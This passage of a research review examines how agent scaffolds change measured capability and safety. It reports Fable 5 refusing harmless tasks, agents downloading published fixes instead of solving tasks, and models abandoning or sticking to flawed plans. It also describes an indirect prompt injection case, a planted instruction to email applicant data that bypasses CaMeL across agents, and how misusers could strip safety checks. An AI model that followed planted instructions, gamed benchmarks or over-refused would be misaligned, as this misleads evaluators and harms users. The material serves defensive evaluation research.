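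A difference between scaffolds can also be statistically significant in one run but not in another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). On its own, the second run could have been published as evidence of a scaffold effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

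### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

When two scaffolds run the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree can show which is better. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, two scaffolds disagreed on about 14% of tasks, which is roughly 6 out of 45. If the scaffolds were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all six would favour the same scaffold is

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

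That is just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five disagreements, the chance is about 6%, so the result would not be significant even if all five went the same way.

At that rate of disagreement, 45 tasks are too few to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of any size. A true difference of 12.9 points would be detected only half the time. With about 445 tasks, a single run of each scaffold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points. By the same reasoning as before, the smallest detectable difference between two models' gains would be larger, roughly 7 points.

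By this standard, the evidence that structure helps weak models is stronger than the evidence that it harms strong ones. The weakest Nemotron model gained about 12 points from planning on 500 tasks, well above the limit, while the largest lost 2 points, well below it. If the harm to strong models is usually only a few points, most existing studies would not detect it, and the harm that some do report may be partly due to chance.

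### Effects that appear in only some pairings

*What Does a Harness Buy?* did find some differences too large to dismiss as chance. The table lists four models in order of score and compares their results in the fuller scaffolds with their results in mini-SWE-agent on the larger set of tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (% passed) | Claude Code (difference in points) | OpenCode (difference in points) |
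|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | −1.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | −1.4 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | +2.0 | +0.3 |

The two weaker models did worse in the fuller scaffolds and the two stronger ones did slightly better, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The variation between models is significant for OpenCode (p < 0.001) but falls just short of significance for Claude Code (p = 0.06).

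However, Qwen3.8-27B's large loss in OpenCode probably has more to do with a limit on response length than with planning. Both fuller scaffolds limit the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). Neither scaffold forces the model to follow a plan, so the table is better evidence about how much a scaffold's details matter than about planning structures.

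On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 in each of two runs with OpenCode, but 21 and 20 in two runs with mini-SWE-agent, an average difference of 14 percentage points. This is the largest of 21 comparisons, so it probably overstates the true effect, although the 90% interval of 7 to 23 points excludes zero. On the other 445 tasks, the model's scores with the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points.

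With its private reasoning turned off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and 2 to 3 points higher in the two fuller scaffolds. This would be expected if the fuller scaffolds supplied some of the planning that the model otherwise did itself. But 11 points is 5 tasks out of 45, so the result needs repeating.

### Why other comparisons find larger effects

Two smaller coding studies also found modest differences in success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models once in each of three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap came close to being distinguishable from zero. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with one using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Arjmandi's average differences were only about 1 point, but the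 interval for Opus 4.8 ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points. Neither study could rule out a 5-point effect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that scaffold effects are small.

Public leaderboards suggest much larger scaffold effects. *How good is your harness?* separates the contributions of models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and concludes that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a model whose score on the benchmark rose from 69.7% to 77.0% when only the scaffold changed. Random variation between runs probably isn't the main explanation, because official entries make five attempts at each task, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that the gaps between scaffolds are well above most of the reported standard errors.

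Developers, however, choose which combinations to submit to a leaderboard and can tune a scaffold before submitting it. Luck also tends to raise the top score. If ten scaffolds were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top score would typically be about 2.3 points above the average.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard than models did. They compared a general-purpose baseline scaffold mostly with scaffolds built for specific benchmarks. They point out that a weaker baseline, such as one without tools, would have made the same alternatives look far better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared three well-developed coding scaffolds on coding tasks, where one would expect smaller differences.

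The two analyses also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues first accounted for the benchmark and the price of each run, then checked how much more of the variation in accuracy they could explain by adding either the models or the scaffolds. In this analysis, a scaffold that reaches the same accuracy at ten times the price counts as worse. Their result is therefore compatible with the coding studies, in which scaffolds differed greatly in cost but little in success.

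Less specialised scaffolds can also differ greatly in success. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 350 coding tasks. In single runs, five scaffolds were up to 27.4 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 12.5 points apart with GLM 5.1. A later version used seven scaffolds and averaged three runs of each. The largest gap was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, far more than chance would produce, but only about 10 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which generally scored higher. This fits the milder prediction that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models.

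Shares of variance can also mislead, because they depend on what a study averages before calculating them. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed results task by task and found that the interaction between model and scaffold was small, while task difficulty alone accounted for 32.8% of the variation and differences between benchmarks for 25.8%. Averaging over tasks removes their differences in difficulty from the total, so the same scaffold could account for a large share of the variation in average scores but a tiny share in a task-by-task analysis.

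### Scaffolds that change the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safe a model appears. Six models answered questions about social bias (the BBQ benchmark), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and which requests to refuse. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into smaller ones for separate model calls and then combined their answers. The study analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected, after exclusions.

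Models answered safely 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce, a drop of 7.3 points from direct answers. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the drop in map-reduce was 5.6 points.

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into smaller ones. In a check of 150 map-reduce runs, half of the original questions contained options, but almost none of the smaller questions did. The final call received the options again and had to choose one based on answers that other calls had written without them.

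Gringras then put the answer options back into every call and repeated 200 of the bias and misconception questions with five models. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
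| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share recovered ranged from none for Llama 4 to 91% for Opus. Restoring the options also added an instruction to consider them, which may explain some of the recovery. The remaining loss could come from splitting the question, since each call still received only part of the problem.

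Removing the answer options does not lower safety scores in general. In a separate experiment, models answering complete questions scored higher without options than with them on bias (99.2% against 94.3%), misconceptions (85.0% against 79.3%) and sycophancy (53.3% against 33.7%). Some of these gaps may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. In map-reduce, the harm probably arises when the last call has to match free-form answers to a fixed list of options.

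The 7.3-point loss is real for anyone who puts these questions through this scaffold, but it is poor evidence that map-reduce makes a model less safe in ordinary use, where people rarely provide a list of answers to choose from.

The sycophancy results resemble the invented example above. Map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points because two large effects cancelled out. Opus's rate fell by 16.8 points, and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points.

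Gringras reports that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. A calculation from the four overall rates gives a similar figure for the scaffold, about 0.4%. The scaffold's share is small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so answers vary a lot whatever the scaffold. An evaluator who looked only at this share could overlook the 7.3-point loss, which means about one fewer safe answer in every 14.

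Some effects remained when the question stayed intact. The critic scaffold kept the answer options, and its overall effect was under 1 point. But on bias questions where the passage gave enough information to answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Where the passage didn't give enough information, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic seems to have pushed models towards answering "unknown" even when they had the facts. Missing options cannot explain this change in the models' behavior.

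### Adapters, time limits and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench grades a patch, a file that lists changes to the code in a strict format. A general-purpose agent may fix the bug but then report its success in prose, which the grading program can't use. Someone has to write an adapter, the code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues compared two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, using the same model, GLM 5.1. With the basic adapter, the model wrote the patch itself and scored 19.1%. Many patches had wrong line numbers or other formatting errors and could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files, a program generated the patch from those edits, and the score was 73.4%. In the later version of the study, with three runs of each adapter, the scores were 19.3% and 71.2%. The full adapter also included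 other improvements, such as preparing the workspace better, so not all of the gain came from the patch format. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first score would have greatly underestimated the agent's programming ability.

This gap is far larger than the difference that any scaffold in the study made once it had a full adapter. Errors in marking code can produce gaps almost as large. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found that a bug in the code that read the answers had created a false 48-point gap on factual questions. In Wang and colleagues' medical tests, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent delivered an answer than in how good its answers were on questions answered under every scaffold. A missing answer is a failure for a hospital whatever the reason, but it may be a very poor measure of medical knowledge.

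How a study scores runs that reach the time limit can reverse a comparison. Arjmandi had planned to count any run that reached the 20-minute limit as a failure, but the study graded whatever patch existed when time ran out. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those had a correct patch. Anthropic's scaffold reached the limit once. Under the original rule, deepagents would have solved 43% of the tasks instead of 50%, and Anthropic's scaffold would have been nearly 6 points ahead instead of about 1 point behind.

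Some agents look up the answer instead of working it out. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, agents had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. Of the scored runs that downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded these results and repeated the tests offline. Zheng and colleagues found fixes in the project history stored inside some test environments. Removing them lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

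Leaks like these can create a false interaction between model and scaffold. The Claude models downloaded the fix in only 4 of 445 runs, so a scaffold with web search would have raised the DeepSeek and Qwen scores while leaving Claude's almost unchanged. The scaffold would then appear to help only the weaker models.

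## Scaffolds built for safety and what they do to task performance

A safety scaffold can structure the agent's work by making it write a plan, restrict the agent to planned or permitted actions, or have a person, a fixed rule or a second model check the plan or the actions. Most designs combine these functions, so a scaffold that lowers a score overall may still contain a part that raises it.

### How each function can help or hurt

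Structuring a model's work has the same effects whether it is done for safety or performance. A plan can keep a weak model from abandoning a task, but it can also be wrong if it is made too early.

Restricting an agent's actions can stop it from ruining its own work, for example by deleting files it needs, but it hurts performance when the task turns out to require something the scaffold has ruled out. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDyn, which has 60 ordinary tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds in earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them with no defence and 6.7% with Tool Filter, which limits the agent to some of its tools.

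Checking can catch a mistake before it does damage, but it can also stop good work, and that risk grows with the length of the task. If a check wrongly blocks a share q of harmless actions, and each block ends the task, the chance that a task of n actions gets through is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance of a false alarm on each action, is 1%, then 90% of 10-action tasks finish without one, but only 67% of 40-action tasks do. False alarms do less harm if the agent can try again. Checks can also make a model too cautious, as Gringras's critic did when it pushed models towards answering "unknown".

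The effect of restrictions and checks on task performance looks better when someone is attacking the agent. When attackers had planted instructions in its data, GPT-4o-mini completed 35.4% of its users' tasks without a defence and 47.5% with ActGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues designed.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Attackers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages or databases that an agent reads. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and one applicant's record contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads that record in the same prompt as the user's request, and may follow the planted instruction as well as the user's.

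CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the data. If the user asks for a summary of some records to be sent to Julie, for example, the planning model writes a short Python program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends her the summary.

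An interpreter then runs the program and stores the records in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the records and writes the summary. The planted instruction reaches only this model, which has no tools and so cannot send an email.

The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and can apply a security policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private records to anyone without permission to read them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, where a planted instruction can still leak private data in a plausible message if the sandbox allows email.

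CaMeL therefore combines all three functions. The program provides the structure, the interpreter restricts the agent to it, and the policies check each call. The planted text can still make the summary false or affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

The division between reading and deciding can also be used without the rest of CaMeL. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) borrows it for a monitor in which one role reads untrusted content and another gives the verdict.

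CaMeL's protection makes planning harder because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing an example, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format from what the tool returns. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output.

### Extending the protection to several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that CaMeL can fail when agents delegate work to one another. They split the job-applicant task among an orchestrator, an agent that queried the database, and an agent that sent messages, each with its own CaMeL scaffold. The orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

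Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends to another into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

In tests on MultiAgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited most, since without CaMeL 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded.

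The strongest and weakest models had less to gain from CaMeL. Even without it, none of the attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, although attacks designed for that model might. Only 2.1% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, possibly because it was bad at carrying out any instructions. It completed 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

### What CaMeL costs weaker and stronger models

The same study comes closest to directly testing whether a safety scaffold affects weak and strong models differently. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the five models on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, which left 112. They also ran CaMeL with no security policies, so the results show the effect of setting and enforcing a plan, but not of policy checks.

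CaMeL lowered every model's success rate. The table gives the average loss in points. The row for the three weaker models is calculated from the other two rows.

| Models | Loss with CaMeL in each agent | Loss with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27 | 32 |
| All five | 22 | 25 |

The structure helped none of the models, and it lowered the weaker models' scores by about twice as many points as the stronger models' scores. This is close to the reverse of Luo's "crutch" and "cage".

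Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the agent turned out to need another step partway through a task, but the program had no place for one. In other cases, an agent asked for data about one machine or period and received data about a similar one, and the program continued anyway. A stronger model can presumably foresee more of these problems and write branches to handle them. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect CaMeL to reduce task performance less as models get better at planning and writing code.

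With 112 tasks, each model's loss is uncertain by roughly 10 points, so the exact order of the models means little. The 14-point gap between the two groups is probably real, but strength may not explain it, because the five models come from three companies and differ in many other ways. On MultiAgentDojo, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 again lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the losses did not follow strength exactly. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks on that benchmark, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test.

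Starace's results on GAIA make the pattern more believable, because having to plan without tools clearly hurt only Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested on it.

### Tasks that change course

AgentDyn is a harder test for a fixed plan. Its tasks are longer than those in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Peters-Gill and colleagues based MultiAgentDojo. Some also require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in other people's documents, and CaMeL's planning model can't read such instructions.

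Wang and colleagues compared CaMeL with three other defences that control an agent's actions. Progent applies permission rules to tool calls. DRIFT plans the sequence of tools in advance, checks each action against the plan and looks for planted text. ActGuard predicts only the next one to three tools, and flags unexpected tool calls without forbidding them. Before each action, it looks for outside text that may have influenced the agent's choice, and a second model classifies that text as malicious or not. If the text is malicious, ActGuard blanks it out and the agent chooses again.

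The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column is for a prompt that repeats the user's request after outside text and restricts nothing.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT | ActGuard | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 0 | 0 | 33.9 | 60.0 | 15.0 |

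DRIFT raised Gemini's score and halved DeepSeek's, but this may not show that structure helps weak models and holds back strong ones. Simply repeating the request raised Gemini's score by almost as much and cut DeepSeek's by 55 points. A harmless reminder should not hurt a strong model that badly, so DeepSeek may have had trouble with the way the testing software presented several of the defences. Gemini scored only 5% without a defence, or three tasks out of 60, which suggests that something else was going wrong there too.

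The GPT-4o-mini results are easier to trust, because the reminder hardly changed them. They show large drops in task performance with CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT, and no drop with ActGuard. CaMeL scored zero with every model, which could partly reflect how it was set up, because it depends heavily on descriptions of tool outputs. Its design also suits these tasks poorly.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well agents could predict their own tool use when there was no attack. Plans for the whole task matched what the agents went on to do only 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. When agents named up to three candidates for the next tool, they were right 59% to 72% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because predicting one step with three guesses is much easier than predicting a whole sequence, but the first shows that agents would rarely have kept to a plan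 fixed at the start.

Structuring may also explain part of ActGuard's good scores. Its prompt includes instructions to explain each tool call briefly and to keep using tools until the task is complete. These instructions could help a model that tends to stop early, as planning helped Nemotron-3 30B, even if the safety check had no effect.

### Checking actions and approving plans

Checking each step an agent plans and halting the task if a step looks dangerous is simple but works poorly. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on agents that plan household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4 as the checker. GPT-4 blocked some dangerous actions but also rejected many safe tasks.

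The safety scaffold made almost no difference on long tasks with hidden dangers. In one example, the agent had to turn a stove burner off within two steps of turning it on. No single step in such a plan looks dangerous, so a reviewer that checks steps one at a time can easily miss the problem.

Bad safety checks also hurt the performance of strong models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter that removes text it flags as a likely attack. The filter reduced the success rate of standard attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the model's success rate on tasks without attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%. For an agent that is rarely attacked, this loss far outweighs the added protection.

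The reviewer's ability matters as well as the agent's. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as ActGuard's reviewer, 69% of the text it flagged was malicious, and the agent completed 24.0% of its tasks under attack. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, the figures rose to 87.5% and 47.5%. Both reviewers caught more than 97% of the malicious text, so the difference came mainly from false alarms, which removed information the agent needed. A weak model that reviews its own work could therefore lose more task performance than the same model with a stronger reviewer.

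Approving a plan once, before the work begins, avoids repeated false alarms. But whoever approves it knows no more about the task than the planner did. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they are given, so approval also does little unless the scaffold enforces the plan. If it does, an agent that discovers something unexpected faces the same problem as CaMeL. Letting the agent revise the plan solves that, but someone then has to approve each revision, and on a long task these reviews can become almost as frequent as checks on individual actions.

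### Adding safety checks one at a time

*SafeMind* (2025) measured both safety and task success for an agent that plans a household robot's actions. The agent ran on GPT-4o and had a planner and an executor. Its developers then added three checks.

Before the planner starts, the task check looks up safety rules relevant to the request, such as keeping electrical devices away from water. The plan check compares the plan with the scene, looks up further rules and has the planner revise the plan if necessary. The action check reviews the final list of actions and sends it back to the planner or executor if it breaks a rule.

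The next table shows the effect of each addition, in per cent. For dangerous requests and dangerous surroundings, the success columns show results on matching harmless tasks. Explicit requirements are safety conditions stated in the request, such as a time limit. The first row comes from a slightly larger set of tasks because the agents' test left out the 300 tasks that the safety rules came from.

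| Version | Dangerous requests: safe | Harmless requests: success | Dangerous surroundings: safe | Harmless surroundings: success | Explicit requirements: safe | Explicit requirements: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 10.3 | 92.6 | 19.1 | 97.7 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| Planner and executor | 18.6 | 87.1 | 37.2 | 96.9 | 77.6 | 96.2 |
| With task check added | 42.4 | 89.9 | 56.1 | 97.0 | 77.8 | 97.6 |
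| With plan check added | 56.9 | 86.8 | 72.6 | 97.9 | 78.5 | 97.1 |
| With action check added | 58.1 | 87.4 | 72.8 | 97.7 | 92.5 | 98.3 |

The checks made the agent much safer and barely reduced its success rate. The GPT-4 filter in *SafeAgentBench* had very different results, probably because most of these checks gave the planner information or sent work back for correction instead of just stopping the task.

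Splitting planning from execution made the agent somewhat better at avoiding dangers that nobody had mentioned, but worse at meeting requirements that the user had spelled out. Many of those requirements limited the number of steps, and a high-level plan can satisfy such a limit while the executor's more detailed actions break it. The action check, which covers the detailed actions, offset this loss.

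Another model judged the agent's written list of actions against a description of the scene, and no robot or simulator carried the actions out. The tasks were easy, with success rates mostly above 95%, so the test would have shown a large loss in performance but not a large gain. The safety rules came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so the checks might help less with unfamiliar dangers.

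### A prefix that makes an agent more likely to refuse

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much lighter intervention called PING, which adds a sentence at the start of the agent's reply and lets the model continue from there. In one example, the sentence commits the model to doing constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. PING prompts the model to check the request itself, without imposing a plan or blocking any tools.

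The researchers found that training models on ordinary agent work made them more capable and more willing to carry out harmful requests. To counter this, they had a stronger model write five candidate prefixes in each of 20 rounds. They then chose the one that best made the agent refuse harmful tasks while still attempting harmless ones.

On average, PING raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by 66.2 points for web agents and 44.6 points for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points for both kinds of agent. Some models lost more. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 83.9% to 79.0% on the coding benchmark.

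The wording of the prefix made a big difference. When every reply began with just "I can't", a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on ordinary web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on the coding benchmark. PING lowered task success so little at least partly because its developers selected the prefix for task performance as well as safety. A developer who tunes a safety scaffold only to stop harm should expect a larger drop in performance.

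The study covered five small or mid-range models, three in both areas and two only in coding, so it does not show whether a frontier model would lose more or less.

### How far the evidence from performance scaffolds carries over

Few studies have tested the same safety scaffold on both weak and strong models. Besides the CaMeL results, *Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026) compared two models that planned routes for a robot under the same written safety rules, with prompts from 226 people new to the task. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, produced more plans that risked a collision. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rules more strictly and tended to refuse when a task was too hard for it. Written rules may therefore be enough for some strong models where a weak one needs enforcement, but the comparison doesn't show how the rules affected either model's success at the task.

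The general claim that safety scaffolds help weaker models is therefore mostly an inference from scaffolds built for performance. The inference is reasonable for plans that the agent can revise, because a to-do list that stops a weak model from quitting should do so whether its author wanted higher scores or easier oversight.

The inference is much weaker for plans that the agent cannot revise. The drop in performance under CaMeL and Haiku's result both suggest that weak models lose the most when they must plan before seeing the data. The inference is also weak for safety checks, because they may reject work that would have completed the task. A rater in a performance scaffold instead sends work back because it is unfinished or wrong, which should raise the success rate if the rater is accurate.

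### Keeping the plan and deleting the checks

People who run a model in their own software choose its scaffold, so they can copy the parts of a safety scaffold that improve performance and leave out the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that structuring raises a model's success on some task by 8 points, restricting lowers it by 6 and checking lowers it by 5. The complete scaffold lowers success by 3 points, so evaluators who test only the complete scaffold might conclude that it makes the model slightly less capable. To find the 8-point gain available to someone who keeps only the structuring, they would have to measure each function separately.

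*SafeMind* shows that a scaffold's safety checks can be removed with little loss of performance. Removing its three checks would lower the finished agent's success by at most about 2 points in any category, but would cut its rate of safe responses to dangerous requests from 58.1% to 18.6%. In that study, however, a misuser would have no performance reason to keep the planner, because GPT-4o alone did slightly better on harmless tasks than the planner and executor did.

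Yin and colleagues provide a better example of a scaffold that improves task performance without making the agent more cautious. They added ReAct's reasoning steps to ProgPrompt, an agent that writes its plans as programs. The share of long tasks it completed safely rose from 50% to 71%, while the share of explicitly dangerous tasks it refused or deliberately failed barely changed, from 25% to 23%.

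Better planning could also remove some accidental protection. Yin and colleagues estimated why their agents failed at dangerous tasks, using each agent's success on similar safe tasks to gauge its planning ability. In all nine agent designs, poor planning prevented more harm than refusal and deliberate failure combined. A scaffold that fixes poor planning would then make these agents more dangerous when a user wants the harmful task done.

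Other safety scaffolds have restrictions that are harder to remove. In CaMeL, the program that sets out the plan also restricts what the agent can do. A misuser could let the planning model read tool outputs and revise its program, but that would be a different scaffold, and CaMeL's scores do not measure how well it would work. Some checks may also raise success rates by catching ordinary mistakes, and deleting them would lose that benefit. But a misuser could keep the reviewer that makes these checks and instruct it to look for errors and ignore danger.

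Whether users can remove the safety checks depends mostly on who controls the software. If a company runs the checks on its own servers and offers the agent only as a finished product, customers cannot simply delete the checks. Customers with direct access to the model can build a different scaffold around it, though the company can still screen requests and replies. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run it with the scaffold's planning part and none of its checks.

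## When the choice of scaffold leads an evaluation to misjudge risk

An evaluator usually tests a new model in one or two scaffolds, but people who later misuse it can try as many as they like. For misuse, the error in an evaluation is therefore

misuse error = capability ceiling − measured score

A positive error means that the model looked less capable than it is. A measured score can exceed the ceiling only through luck or faulty marking, so the claim that evaluations underestimate models is partly true by definition. We need evidence to determine how large the error is and which models it affects.

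For ordinary use, the right comparison is with the scaffold that people will actually have:

deployment error = score in the deployed scaffold − measured score

This error can be positive or negative, because the evaluator's scaffold may be worse or better than the one in the product. Both formulas also assume equal budgets. An evaluator who stops every attempt at 2 million tokens learns little about what an attacker could do with a hundred times as many.

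### Two models and a 50% threshold

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of a set of harmful tasks. It has two models and two scaffolds to test them in, and the true scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Structured scaffold | Misuse error if the evaluator uses only the worse scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 52% | 32 points |
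| Strong | 58% | 46% | 12 points |

Both models are dangerous by the company's standard. If the company used only the minimal scaffold, it would identify the strong model as dangerous but clear the weak one. If it used only the structured scaffold, it would clear the strong model, identify the weak one as dangerous, and conclude that the weak model was more capable. Averaging the scores from the two scaffolds gives 36% for the weak model and 52% for the strong one, so the company would still clear the weak model.

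An error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the measured score and the ceiling. If the strong model scored 70% and 82% instead of 46% and 58%, the same 12-point error would not change the decision. For deployment, the correct score depends on which scaffold the product uses. If the strong model's users will only ever have the structured scaffold, 46% is correct and 58% is too high.

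The example assumes that structure lowers the strong model's score. If the strong model scored 60% with structure, the company could flag both models using the structured scaffold alone. There is better evidence that structure helps some weak models than that it harms strong ones, so the better-supported danger is clearing a weak model after testing it only in a minimal scaffold. That mistake could matter a good deal because weaker models are cheaper to run in large numbers.

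### The direction of the error

The table lists the likely error for five choices that an evaluator might make.

| What the evaluator ran | Error for misuse | Models most affected | Error for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Underestimates capability, often by a lot | Any model that can use tools | Underestimates what agents can do, and may misjudge their conduct in either direction |
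| One generic scaffold | Underestimates | Weak models on routine tasks, strong models on long, open ones | Either direction |
| A rigid planning structure | Underestimates | Strong models that plan well unaided, and weak models that plan badly | Small if the product has the same structure, otherwise usually an underestimate |
| A safety scaffold left on | Underestimates if misusers can remove it | Weaker models in the case of CaMeL, unclear for other designs | Small if the product keeps it on |
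| The best of many scaffolds | Smallest underestimate, and sometimes an overestimate | Models close to the threshold | Overestimates unless users have the same scaffold |

A rigid plan can hold back a strong model even when the model wrote it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to untick items on a list. This is only one run, but this kind of failure would lower a capable model's score without showing any lack of ability.

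A safety scaffold can cause a larger error. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' study, CaMeL lowered scores by 27 points for the weaker models and 13 for the stronger ones. If it lowered scores on harmful tasks by as much, a weak model able to complete 60% of them would score 33%, and a strong model with the same ability would score 47%. A company with a 50% threshold would approve both. Testing without the scaffold might not show the models' full capability either, because someone misusing a model may be able to keep the scaffold's planning and remove its checks.

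Running many scaffolds and keeping the best score reduces these errors, but luck inflates the top score, as it does on leaderboards. If a model's true score is 48% in each of ten scaffolds and reruns vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, at least one of ten single runs has about a 62% chance of scoring above 50%. In misuse evaluations, a false alarm from a 2-point overestimate is probably acceptable. For deployment, the best score is also misleading because most users will have a different scaffold.

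### From questionnaire answers to agent behaviour

Many safety tests use no scaffold. They describe a situation to a model, often with a list of possible actions, and ask what it would do or which action is right. These tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave.

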